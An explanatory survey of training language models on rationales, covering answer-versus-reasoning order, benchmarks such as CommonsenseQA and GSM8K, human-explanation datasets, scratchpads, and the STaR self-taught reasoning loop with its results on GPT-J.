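# Training language models on explanations: rationale-augmented training and the STaR method

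## What it means to train a model on explanations

Rationale-augmented training means training a language model on text that explains why an answer is right, along with the answer itself. Ordinary training data for question answering pairs each question with its correct answer. Rationale-augmented data adds an explanation, or rationale, such as the working of a sum or a sentence on why one option fits and the others do not. People can write the rationales, as can a stronger model or the model being trained. STaR (the Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022) takes the last approach and trains a model on those of its own rationales that reach the right answer. The practice is now routine, and *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes training on long written reasoning as a foundation of current reasoning models.

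### How a language model learns and produces text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, a training program runs the model over a huge body of text, compares its probabilities at each position with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the target at each position is simply the next token. Xiao and Zhu (2025) call this self-supervised learning in *Foundations of Large Language Models*.

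Pre-training produces a model that continues text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pre-trained, gives George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Fine-tuning, the simplest kind of further training, changes the model's weights using the same next-token procedure as pre-training, but on a much smaller set of chosen examples.

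Prompting doesn't change a model's weights. The user puts instructions, explanations or examples before the question, and the model's probabilities change because they depend on all the text so far. In few-shot prompting, the user includes a few worked examples. Inference-time guidance is a broader term for all such help, where inference means running a trained model. This guidance has an effect only while it is in the prompt, whereas fine-tuning affects how the model answers every later question.

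To generate text from the model, a program samples: it draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until it draws a token that marks the end. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At zero the program always takes the most probable token, and at higher values repeated runs give different texts. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled one solution per problem at temperature 0 to measure accuracy, and a hundred at 0.7 to measure how often at least one was correct. When models write their own training data, repeated attempts at the same problem can be used to produce it.

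### Rationales, explanations and their order

Hase and Bansal (2021) point out in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* that "explanation" has no agreed definition in machine learning. They use it for whatever a person would write when asked why a data point has its label. This makes it a broad term, covering any text that gives a reason why an answer or action is right, whether the text comes before or after the answer or action. A rationale is text that leads from a question to its answer. A chain of thought is a rationale that the model writes before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, preferred "chain of thought" to "solution" or "explanation" partly because solutions and explanations usually come after the answer.

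The order matters because the model generates from left to right. Write $x$ for the question, $r$ for the reasoning and $a$ for the answer. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything to its left, so the two possible orders break up differently:

$$\text{reasoning first:}\quad p(r \mid x)\; p(a \mid x, r)$$

$$\text{answer first:}\quad p(a \mid x)\; p(r \mid x, a)$$

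In the upper line the answer's probability depends on $r$. A subtotal in the reasoning is there on the page, so to speak, when the model computes the answer. In the lower line $r$ is missing from the answer's term. By the time the first word of the explanation appears the answer is already fixed, and the explanation can only be fitted to it. So when the model is in use, only text written before the answer can affect the answer. (It need not. A model can write a rationale and give an answer that owes little to it.)

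Models have been trained to give their reasoning either before or after the answer. WT5, a Google model described in *WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), gives the answer first. For a film review that complains about the acting, its training target is "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". *Putting on the Thinking Hats*, a survey by Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), calls the reasoning-first order "pre-thinking" and finds it the most widely used. Its drawback, according to the survey, is that a small slip early in the reasoning can grow into a wrong answer. "Post-thinking", which puts the answer first, avoids this and answers faster, but loses the chance to break a problem into parts. The survey also describes a third arrangement, in which a label before the question tells the model whether to produce the reasoning or the answer, and the two never appear in the same text.

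### One problem in four formats

A grade-school textbook problem might read: *A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50 rolls. How many rolls are left?* There are four ways to include it in training data or a prompt.

| Format | Text the model receives | Text it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Question and answer | The problem | 22 |
| (b) Rationale before the answer | The problem | 6 trays of 12 rolls make 72 rolls. 72 − 50 = 22. The answer is 22. |
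| (c) Explanation after the answer | The problem | The answer is 22. 6 trays of 12 rolls make 72 rolls, and 72 − 50 = 22. |
| (d) Prompt with a worked example | *A farmer packs 4 boxes with 9 eggs each and drops 5 eggs. How many eggs are whole?* 4 boxes of 9 eggs make 36 eggs. 36 − 5 = 31. The answer is 31. Then the baker's problem. | Nothing |

In (a), training rewards the model only for assigning a high probability to "22" immediately after the question, so the multiplication and the subtraction must both happen inside the computation that produces that number. In (b), every token of the rationale and the answer is a target. A model trained this way writes "72" first and then only has to subtract. The targets in (c) contain the same arithmetic, but "22" comes before it, so when the model is in use, its operator can cut off the output after the answer without losing anything. In (d), no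 training takes place. The model's weights stay the same, and it will probably copy the layout of the farmer's problem, including the steps. If the example had given only "31", the model would more likely reply with just a number.

Fine-tuning on (a), (b) or (c) minimizes the same quantity, the loss. For a question $x$ and a target text $y$ it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

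where $y_t$ is the target's token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the target tokens before it. The loss is zero if the model gives every target token probability one, and it grows as those probabilities fall. The question's own tokens usually do not count. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reason: the model should learn to respond to questions, not to predict them. This was not always the convention, and Cobbe and colleagues computed the loss over all training tokens.

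In (b), the final answer takes up a token or two out of perhaps thirty, so nearly all of the loss comes from the rationale. The loss can therefore fall because the model has got better at wording rationales, even if its arithmetic hasn't improved. To address this, SFTKey, a method listed by Yu and colleagues, computes the loss only on the answer tokens.

### The benchmarks

Experiments on rationales tend to use the same few sets of questions, and these differ in whether they come with reasons.

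Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) built *CommonsenseQA* by taking related concepts from ConceptNet, a large graph of everyday knowledge, and paying crowd workers to write questions that only one of the concepts would answer. One question asks where on a river a person can stand to watch water fall without getting wet. The answer is a bridge, and the wrong options include a waterfall and a stream. There are 12,247 questions with five choices each, so random guessing scores 20%. People scored 89%, and the best model of 2018 scored 56%. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), who used the 9,741 training questions in *STaR*, mention many typos and some fundamentally ambiguous questions.

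Cobbe and colleagues published GSM8K, a dataset of about 8,500 grade-school word problems much like the baker's. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic and comes with a solution that a person wrote in ordinary language. They asked the writers to explain as much of their work as possible, in their own style. Zelikman and colleagues count 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems.

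MATH-500 is harder. Its problems come from MATH, a collection of 12,500 American high-school competition problems covering seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. Every problem has a full written solution and a final answer in a marked box, so a program can check answers. On a sample of twenty problems, a university student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into the training set to get more training data, and tested on the remaining 500. Later researchers kept those 500 as a benchmark.

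The MATH dataset includes problems from several competitions, including the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Hendrycks and colleagues rate the AIME problems level 5, the hardest. Researchers also use AIME as a separate test.

### What the order does in experiments

Early results on GSM8K showed a clear benefit from writing the steps first. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters (weights) on the full solutions, format (b), and it solved 20.6% of the test problems. When they fine-tuned the same model to output only the answer, format (a), it solved 5.2% of the same problems.

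Hendrycks and colleagues got the opposite result on MATH in the same year. Their largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 6.9% when it gave the answer directly and 5.3% when it wrote out a solution first. They suspected a snowball effect, in which one mistake leads to more. That seems plausible for such a weak model on such hard problems. The model that scored 6.9% had trained on both solutions and answers, in separate texts. When the researchers trained it on answers alone, accuracy fell to 6.3%. This difference is small but more informative, because it shows that training on solutions helped a little even when the model didn't write one out.

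Written reasons can therefore also affect a model's answers through training. A reason placed after the answer, or in a separate text, cannot influence the answer during generation, but training on each of its tokens changes the weights that produce later answers. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) measured how much this can help in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*. They had a larger model write rationales for three sets of multiple-choice questions and trained small models on them, with the rationale either before or after the answer. GPT-2 scored 63.1% on CommonsenseQA with no rationales in training, 67.2% with rationales before the answer, and 70.9% with the same rationales after it. The three conditions ranked in the same order for the other two models and on the other two question sets.

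Then they shuffled the words of each rationale. GPT-2's accuracy fell to 34.6% when the shuffled text came before the answer, far below the model with no rationales, but was still 69.6% when the text came after it. So the small model was not learning a line of argument from the text after the answer. Further tests in the paper suggest that a few key words linking the question to the answer were enough. These are small models on questions that a person answers in one step, and the result may not hold for problems that need intermediate steps. It also doesn't carry over to prompts. When Wei and colleagues put the reasoning after the answer in their worked examples, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning.

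More recently, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders in two models that answer questions about images. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, they gave both models the same instructions and changed only whether the explanation or the answer came first. Neither order was better for every model and every task. One task was to judge whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. On the contradictions, Qwen-VL scored 79.2 with the explanation first and 52.1 with the answer first (on F1, a 100-point scale that penalizes both misses and false alarms), while LLaVA scored 62.4 with the explanation first and 75.6 with the answer first. After fine-tuning on explanations in both orders, the gap shrank to one point for Qwen-VL and about three for LLaVA, with the answer-first order slightly ahead in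 both.

Three questions recur in research on this kind of training. Does a model trained on explanations get more new questions right than one trained on answers alone? Who has to write the explanations, given that CommonsenseQA comes with none and people had to write thousands of solutions for GSM8K? What does training add to prompting, if a few worked examples in the prompt can already get a large model to write out its steps?

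## Training on explanations written by people

Early researchers had people write the explanations, and whether training on them raised accuracy depended a good deal on the task.

### Algebra problems with written solutions

For *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), Ling, Yogatama and colleagues collected 34,202 multiple-choice algebra problems like those in entrance exams for American graduate schools. They showed crowd workers five problems at a time and asked them to pick one and write a similar problem with its own solution, which produced 70,318 more. After the researchers removed near-copies of the test problems, 100,949 remained for training. One problem is to find the probability of drawing two kings from a pack of 52 cards. Its rationale gives the number of ways to draw any two cards (1,326) and the number of ways to draw two kings (6), then the probability, 1/221,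 and finally the letter of the matching option.

An ordinary neural network of the time, trained to write the rationale and then the letter, scored 20.8%, which is about chance with five options. So Ling and colleagues built a model that writes a small program, in which each instruction either outputs the next word or carries out an operation such as a division and stores the result. Nobody had written such programs for the training problems, so during training the researchers had to search for programs whose output matched the human text. The search failed without the rationales, because a program that goes straight from the question to the answer may need many hidden steps, and there are far too many candidates to try. If the program also has to output 1,326 and 6 along the way, it needs at most one hidden result between one written word and the next, which made the search possible.

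The new model correctly answered 91 of the 250 test problems (36.4%), and most of those needed only one or two operations. The ordinary network had trained on the same rationales and gained nothing, so the written steps didn't help a network that couldn't carry them out. The quality of the text may also have limited the results. Cobbe and colleagues, who later built GSM8K, criticized the dataset because many of its problems follow a few templates and its solutions had poor quality control.

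### Explaining a label

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added explanations to a much larger dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has about 570,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, a model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). For example, if the first sentence describes an adult holding a stick and the second describes the adult walking away empty-handed, the label is contradiction, and the explanation is that a person holding a stick is using their hands. Crowd workers saw each pair with its correct label, highlighted the words that mattered, and wrote a one-sentence explanation using them. The researchers graded a sample of 1,000 explanations and found an error rate just under 10%.

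They tried two designs. In one, a network chose the label and an added component then wrote an explanation for it. Training minimized a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}$$

Without the weighting, the much longer explanations would dominate the loss. The best value of $\alpha$ was 0.6. Over five runs, the network averaged 83.96% accuracy, compared with 84.01% for the same network trained without explanations. In a sample of 100 pairs, only about 35% of the explanations were correct for the pairs that the network labelled correctly.

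In the other design, one network wrote an explanation and a second network predicted the label from that explanation alone, without seeing the sentences. Accuracy fell to 81.59%, or 81.71% when the first network could look back at individual words as it wrote. The second network scored 96.83% on explanations written by people, so the errors came mainly from the first network's explanations. But the 96.83% partly reflects how people write when they already know the label. For example, a sentence of the form "just because X doesn't mean Y" usually belongs to a neutral pair, whatever X and Y are.

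Training on explanations did have some effect on how the network represented sentences. Camburu and colleagues reused these representations for ten other tasks, such as classifying film reviews. On four tasks, the representations worked significantly better than those from the network trained on labels alone, and on one they worked significantly worse.

### Commonsense questions and an inflated ceiling

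Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, collected human explanations for an early version of CommonsenseQA that had three answer choices per question. They called the collection CoS-E, for Common Sense Explanations. The baseline model was Google's BERT, which is better suited to classifying text than to writing it. It scored 63.8% on 950 held-out questions. When BERT also received the explanations during training, but not during the test, it scored 65.5%, a gain of about 16 questions.

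The larger gain came from a method called CAGE (Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations). Rajani and colleagues fine-tuned GPT, an early OpenAI model, to generate explanations like the human ones when given the question and the answer choices, but not the correct answer. BERT then received GPT's explanations as input in both training and testing, and reached 72.6% accuracy. Because CAGE adds a second pre-trained model, some of this improvement may have come from GPT's pre-training rather than from the human explanations.

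To see how much explanations could help BERT, Rajani and colleagues also gave it the human explanations during the test, and its accuracy rose to 89.8%. This is an oracle result, meaning one that relies on information a real system would not have. The researchers called the setting unfair because the annotators had seen the correct answer before they wrote. (STaR's rationalization step later gave a model the same advantage.) In fact, 58% of the human explanations contain the correct answer. For example, one question asks what people do in their time off work, and the explanation is that they usually do something relaxing, such as taking trips. The correct choice is "take trips".

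Two further tests suggest that most of the 26-point gain came from explanations that leaked the answer. In the first, BERT scored 84.5% from the explanations and choices without the question. People who tried to guess the answer from the explanation alone scored only 52%, so BERT had probably learned how annotators tend to give answers away. In the second, the researchers kept only explanations that shared no word with any of the choices, and accuracy was 67.6%, less than four points above the baseline. This comparison is rough, since only about 23% of the explanations qualified.

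CAGE's gain also disappeared on a harder, five-choice version of CommonsenseQA, which came out before Rajani and colleagues had finished. On its test set, BERT scored 56.7% alone, 58.2% after training with human explanations, and 55.7% with CAGE. BERT sometimes chose a wrong answer even when GPT's explanation named the correct one.

### Targets, inputs and priors

By 2021 researchers had used explanations in so many ways that the results were hard to compare. Hase and Bansal sorted the methods by where the explanation enters the standard formula for learning a model's weights $\theta$ from inputs $X$ and targets $Y$:

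$$p(\theta \mid X, Y) \;\propto\; p(Y \mid X, \theta)\; p(\theta)$$

An explanation can be a target, part of $Y$, which the model learns to produce, as with the e-SNLI network that labelled first and explained afterwards. It can be an input, part of $X$, as when BERT was given the explanations in CoS-E. Or it can shape the prior $p(\theta)$, which expresses a preference for some weights over others before training on any labels. A researcher might penalize a model for relying on words that annotators didn't highlight. Hase and Bansal reviewed four studies that used free-text explanations as targets and reported that none had found any gain in accuracy, a result they called surprising and possibly concerning.

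They thought inputs were more promising, provided that nobody had to write an explanation for each new question. In their method, the model searches the explanations of past training examples and reads the most relevant ones alongside the question. For a question $x$, an answer $y$ and retrieved explanations $e$,

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{e} p(e \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, e),$$

where $p(e \mid x)$ measures how relevant an explanation looks. The model never retrieves an example's own explanation, so the answer can't leak in the way it did in CoS-E.

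Hase and Bansal tested the method on an artificial task. Each example is a row of 20 integers, and the label depends on whether one integer appears more often than another. The first two numbers in the row determine which integers to count. If a row starts with 962 and 1, the model has to compare how often 80 and 40 appear; if it starts with 962 and 2, it has to compare 17 and 27. The explanation is the list 962, 80, 40, 17, 27. There were 500 such lists, with ten training rows for each. A model without explanations scored about 62%, and one that could retrieve them scored over 98%. Training the model without explanations on ten times as much data raised its accuracy only to 87%.

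On real data, the method produced no statistically significant change in accuracy. The researchers tested it on e-SNLI and on two datasets, TACRED and SemEval, in which the model names the relation between two marked words, such as a person and a spouse. Across nine combinations of dataset and training size, explanations changed accuracy by between −0.35 and +0.63 points. By comparison, doubling the TACRED training data from 5,000 to 10,000 examples added 1.28 points. TACRED and SemEval are weak tests, though, because TACRED has only 169 explanations and SemEval 203.

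From the artificial task, Hase and Bansal drew six conditions for success:

1. The explanation helps the model infer something relevant that is harder to get from the question alone.
2. Some easily computed feature links a new question to the right explanations. When the researchers removed the key from each row, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%.
3. An explanation written for one example bears on others.
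4. The model can work out how to interpret the explanations.
5. The part that answers is already reasonably good before the part that retrieves starts training.
6. The retriever, too, is reasonably good before the answering part trains.

They suspected that at least one condition fails on the real datasets, but couldn't tell which. The fourth condition is less trivial than it sounds. In the artificial task, when two cues always agreed in the training data, explanations that named the real cause of the label did not lead the model to rely on it.

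### Arithmetic, programs and word problems

Results were very different on tasks that take many steps. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before giving the answer. For 29 + 57, the training text shows 9 + 7 = 16, written as 6 with 1 carried, then 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, and ends with 86. A short program can produce this text, so people didn't have to write it. Nye and colleagues argued that a model needs the scratchpad because it has a fixed number of layers and can do only a fixed amount of computation per token. Each written step gives it more computation and a place to store a result.

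They fine-tuned models on 100,000 sums of up to eight digits and tested them on sums of nine and ten digits. Every model failed completely at these lengths without a scratchpad, but with one, larger models were more accurate. Fine-tuning with a scratchpad also raised accuracy at evaluating polynomials, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, from 31.8% to 50.7%. They also asked a model to predict the output of short, artificial Python programs. A scratchpad that listed each line as it ran and the value of every variable afterwards raised accuracy from 20% to 41.5%.

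GSM8K extended this to solutions in ordinary language. Cobbe and colleagues hired freelancers to write the first thousand problems and solutions, then scaled up through a data-labelling company. Other workers solved every problem again, and the researchers fixed or dropped any problem where the answers disagreed. In a second check on a smaller set, workers still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems. Training on these solutions rather than on answers alone gave the large gain already described, though some of it may be due to a calculator. The researchers had marked the arithmetic in the solutions so that a calculator could fill in the results when the model reached them, and this can't help a model that outputs only the final number.

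### Does the explanation do part of the work?

Most of these results could be explained if an explanation raises accuracy when it contains intermediate results that the model needs, but not when it only justifies a label that the model can reach in one step. In a control experiment that supports this, Nye and colleagues took models trained to add with a scratchpad and trained them further to give the sum directly. These models did no better than models that had never seen a scratchpad. So on this task, the model benefited from the steps only when it wrote them out while answering.

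The model must also be able to learn the steps from the available data. When Nye and colleagues trained models on real Python programs from only 374 programming tasks, the scratchpad model got 5.1% of the test tasks right and the direct model got 10.3%. A task counted as right only if the model correctly predicted the output for all three test inputs. On individual inputs, the scratchpad model was slightly ahead, at 24.6% against 22.0%. The researchers then had a language model write 17,000 more programs and ran them to get exact traces. With this extra data, the scratchpad model rose to 17.3% of tasks, while the direct model fell to 5.1%. Adding further traces and single-line examples raised the scratchpad model to 26.6%.

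Other results don't fit the account so well. The explanations in Hase and Bansal's artificial task help by supplying a fact that the model would otherwise have to memorize, not by computing anything. The account also doesn't explain why rationales placed after the answer helped Wadhwa and colleagues' small models on commonsense questions. It therefore explains what a model gains from writing steps better than what it gains from training on them.

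More recent work suggests that on tasks with short labels, the balance between label and explanation matters. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) compares several ways of training on rationales, and only one, called Align, consistently beat training on labels alone. Align weights the label and the rationale separately, much as Camburu and colleagues did, and it worked best when the label had a strong weight. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, also found that rationales sometimes lower accuracy, and that the effect depends on the task's inherent difficulty.

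### A controlled test on scientific problems

Most of these experiments use problems with a right answer. Cohen and Hope (2026), in *MUSE*, tested explanations on open-ended technical problems, which may have many good solutions. They collected 32,557 problems from scientific preprints, each with the solution the preprint's authors chose and their stated reason for choosing it. The reasons came from people, but language models extracted and reworded them. In an audit of 200 records, another model judged that 74% of the rationales gave the authors' real justification and that 61.5% of the records were correct in every respect.

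The researchers fine-tuned two versions each of two 32-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, on the same examples. One version learned to go directly from the problem to the solution, and the other learned to write the rationale first. Both versions then went through a round of reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote four attempts at each problem and training favoured those with the highest scores. The scores came mainly from a smaller model acting as judge. GPT-5 then rated the finished models' solutions to 156 new problems from 1 to 10, with no indication of which model had written each one.

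| Model and measure | Before fine-tuning | Solutions only | Rationales and solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, novelty | 4.21 | 3.09 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3-32B, feasibility | 7.21 | 6.89 | 7.18 |
| Qwen3-32B, technical detail | 4.53 | 3.22 | 4.05 |
| DeepSeek distilled model, novelty | 2.65 | 2.65 | 2.73 |
| DeepSeek distilled model, feasibility | 6.34 | 6.34 | 6.32 |
| DeepSeek distilled model, technical detail | 3.01 | 2.98 | 2.96 |

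For Qwen, the rationales helped on all three measures. The version trained with them gave the better solution on 63% of the problems, and the version trained on solutions alone did so on 21%. For the DeepSeek model, none of the differences was statistically significant. Both fine-tuned versions of Qwen did worse on these problems than the original model. Training on solutions alone lowered Qwen's novelty score by more than a point, and adding the rationales recovered about two thirds of that loss.

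These rationales justify a choice of method and contain few intermediate results, so the account based on intermediate computation predicts little benefit from them. If they helped by breaking hard problems into steps, the gain should also have been larger on more complex problems, but Cohen and Hope found no such relation (a correlation of 0.05). In both models, the gain was larger when the solution was longer relative to the one from the model trained without rationales. The rationales may have led to more substantial proposals, or GPT-5 may tend to score longer answers higher.

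## How STaR turns ten worked examples into a training set

Written solutions helped most on problems with several steps, but someone had to produce them. In 2022 there were two common ways to avoid most of that work. A short program could generate the steps, as Nye and colleagues did for sums, but only for tasks with a known general method. Or a user could put a few worked examples in the prompt, which usually gave lower accuracy than fine-tuning on a large set of plain answers. Zelikman and colleagues' method, STaR, uses the worked examples to make training data. It prompts a model with about ten of them to write rationales for thousands of questions that come only with answers, then trains the model on the rationales that led to correct answers.

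### One round, step by step

The inputs are a pre-trained model, a large set of questions with their correct answers, and the worked examples. Each round goes as follows:

1. Put the worked examples in front of every question, and have the current model write a rationale and an answer. In the first round, the current model is the original one.
2. Compare each answer with the correct one. Where they match, keep the question, the rationale and the answer.
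3. Go back to the questions that the model got wrong. Show each one again with the correct answer as a hint, and have the model write a new rationale and answer.
4. Keep the new rationales that end in the correct answer, and delete the hint from their questions.
5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on everything from steps 2 and 4.
6. Make the fine-tuned model the current model and return to step 1. Stop when accuracy no longer rises.

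The comparison in step 2, the answer filter, uses only the final answer, and nobody reads the rationales. Zelikman and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 rationalization, and they also tested the loop without it.

In symbols, let $M$ be the original model and $M_{n-1}$ the current one. For question $x_i$ with correct answer $y_i$, the current model writes rationale $\hat r_i$ and answer $\hat y_i$, or $\tilde r_i$ and $\tilde y_i$ when it has the hint. Round $n$ is then

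$$\mathcal{D}_n=\{(x_i,\hat r_i,y_i) : \hat y_i=y_i\}$$

$$\mathcal{D}^{\text{hint}}_n=\{(x_i,\tilde r_i,y_i) : \hat y_i\neq y_i,\ \tilde y_i=y_i\}$$

$$M_n=\text{train}(M,\ \mathcal{D}_n\cup\mathcal{D}^{\text{hint}}_n)$$

The hinted set stores each question $x_i$ without the hint, so the training text looks as if the model had found the rationale unaided. The last line trains the original model $M$ rather than $M_{n-1}$, the model from the previous iteration. The loop roughly maximizes the expected number of correct answers, an objective that later methods pursue more directly.

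### Grapes, baskets and barking

One of the worked examples for CommonsenseQA asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. The choices are a mouth, a grocery cart, a super market, a fruit basket and a fruit market. The rationale reasons that the answer should be the place where groceries go before the checkout, that a grocery cart makes the most sense, and that the answer is therefore (b). Zelikman and colleagues took this question and the others from Wei and colleagues' prompt, corrected one wrong answer, and reworded the rationales to refer more explicitly to the relevant knowledge. (They give the number of examples as ten, though their appendix prints seven.)

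In step 1, the model receives the grapes question with its rationale and answer, then the other examples, then a new question. One new question asks what you could use to carry a small dog, and the choices include a basket, a swimming pool and a dog show. Following the pattern of the examples, the model writes that the answer must be something that can carry a small dog, that baskets are designed to hold things, and that the answer is the basket. This answer matches the one in the dataset, so the rationale and answer go into the training set.

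Another question asks how a dog is likely to communicate with another dog. The original model got this one wrong, so it goes to step 3, where the prompt adds the word "CORRECT" in brackets after "grocery cart" in the grapes example and after "bark" in the new question. The grapes rationale is unchanged, so the example now demonstrates how to argue for a choice that is already marked. The model then writes that dogs bark to communicate with each other, and answers "bark". Step 4 deletes the mark and keeps the rest.

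The form of the hint depends on the task. For GSM8K, it is the final answer in parentheses after the question, and for sums, it is the total, placed before the working. A rationale written with a hint may be fitted to the known answer, and training on it can do harm.

### Why each round restarts from the original model

Zelikman and colleagues restart training each round to avoid overfitting, which means learning the particular training texts too closely to do well on new questions. Because the questions are the same in every round, the easy ones pass the filter every time, often with nearly the same rationale. A model that kept training from round to round would see those texts dozens of times. After a restart, only the text that the latest model wrote carries over from earlier rounds.

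Restarting from the original model in each round improves accuracy slightly. On CommonsenseQA, the full method reached 72.5%, and a version that kept training the same model reached 70.6%.

Restarting also means that every round repeats all of the training. The first round had only 40 training steps, each on a batch of eight sequences of up to 1,024 tokens, and every later round had 20% more steps than the one before. Zelikman and colleagues found that training slowly at the beginning gave better final results. On GSM8K, they had to stop increasing the number of steps at the 30th round, when it had reached 7,912.

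### Expert iteration

The idea of alternating between producing better examples and imitating them came from board games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) called it expert iteration and used it to train a program for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. The program combines an "apprentice", a neural network that suggests a move immediately, with an "expert", a far slower tree search that looks ahead by simulating thousands of continuations.

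In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to produce positions, the expert chooses a move in each position, and a new apprentice learns to imitate those choices. The expert then uses the new apprentice to decide which continuations to search, which makes the expert stronger too. Later apprentices comfortably beat experts from earlier in training. The final program learned from the rules alone and won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a champion Hex program, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, used an independently developed version of the same method.

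Anthony and colleagues also retrained the apprentice from scratch in each round of the basic version. They found that keeping the data from earlier rounds worked substantially better. STaR's published procedure instead builds a new dataset each round.

In STaR the language model is the apprentice, and Zelikman and colleagues compare the answer filter to the expert's feedback. They acknowledge that the comparison is limited because their expert is fixed. The filter can only discard some of what the model has already written, while a tree search can find a move that the network would never have suggested. A question that the model never answers correctly therefore contributes nothing to training, and the loop stalls once the model stops solving new questions. The hint is meant to get training past this point.

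### Sums

Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. Its scores are now dated, but the comparisons between training methods are still useful.

In one test, GPT-J added two numbers of up to five digits each, writing its working in a scratchpad like Nye and colleagues'. The researchers generated 50,000 sums and drew 10,000 of them in each round. With worked examples in the prompt but no training, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. After one round of the loop with hints, it got 32% right. After 16 rounds, its accuracy across all lengths was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a GPT-J trained for 5,000 steps on 10,000 sums without any working. The comparison isn't exact, because STaR could draw on a larger pool of sums.

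With hints, the model improved on sums of several lengths at once, whereas without them it learned one length at a time and did badly on three-digit sums until it could do two-digit ones. This is probably because a scratchpad for addition contains little besides the digits of the two numbers and their total. When the prompt includes the total, the model mostly has to put digits in the right places, so it can produce correct working for sums it can't yet do without a hint.

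In another experiment, the researchers added longer sums to the training from about the 20th round. The model then solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, although it had never trained on sums that long. Training also became less stable, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify.

### Commonsense questions and word problems

The other two tests used CommonsenseQA and GSM8K. The CommonsenseQA scores are for the development set, 1,221 questions that the model didn't train on.

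| Model and method | CommonsenseQA (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, few-shot, answers only | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| GPT-J, few-shot, with rationales | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on answers only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| GPT-J, STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-J, STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |
| LaMDA (137 billion parameters), few-shot, with rationales | 55.6 | – |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on answers only | 73.0 | – |

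On CommonsenseQA, STaR raised GPT-J's accuracy from 36.6% to 72.5%, nearly matching a GPT-3 model about thirty times its size. But much of that rise doesn't depend on rationales, since fine-tuning on the answers alone gives 60.0%. The gain over that baseline is a fairer measure of what the rationales add, and it was 8.8 points without hints and 12.5 with them. STaR also trained on fewer questions than answer-only fine-tuning, because it drops any question without a successful rationale. The version without hints trained on 69.7% of the questions, and the version with hints trained on 86.7%, including 8.5 percentage points from hinted rationales.

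The score of 72.5% probably slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because the researchers ran the loop until accuracy levelled off and reported the best result. On the separate test set, which is known to be harder, the model scored 64.9%. Other models typically lose five to eight points between the two sets, so most of the drop is normal.

In the main experiments, the worked examples appear before each question during both generation and fine-tuning. When Zelikman and colleagues left them out of fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 60.9% without hints, and from 72.5% to 69.9% with hints. At 60.9%, the loop without hints is barely better than training on answers alone, so its advantage depended on keeping the examples in fine-tuning. If the examples are missing when the model generates its rationales, the style of later rationales drifts away from the original ten, which may free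 the model from their limitations but makes the format less predictable.

The researchers also asked crowd workers to compare rationales for 50 questions that GPT-J answered correctly both with few-shot prompting and after STaR without hints. Each question had a rationale from each method and a human explanation collected by Rajani and colleagues. Twenty workers each ranked the three rationales for ten questions by how well they justified the answer. The workers were 30% more likely to rank STaR's rationale above the few-shot one than the reverse, and 74% more likely to prefer it to the human one.

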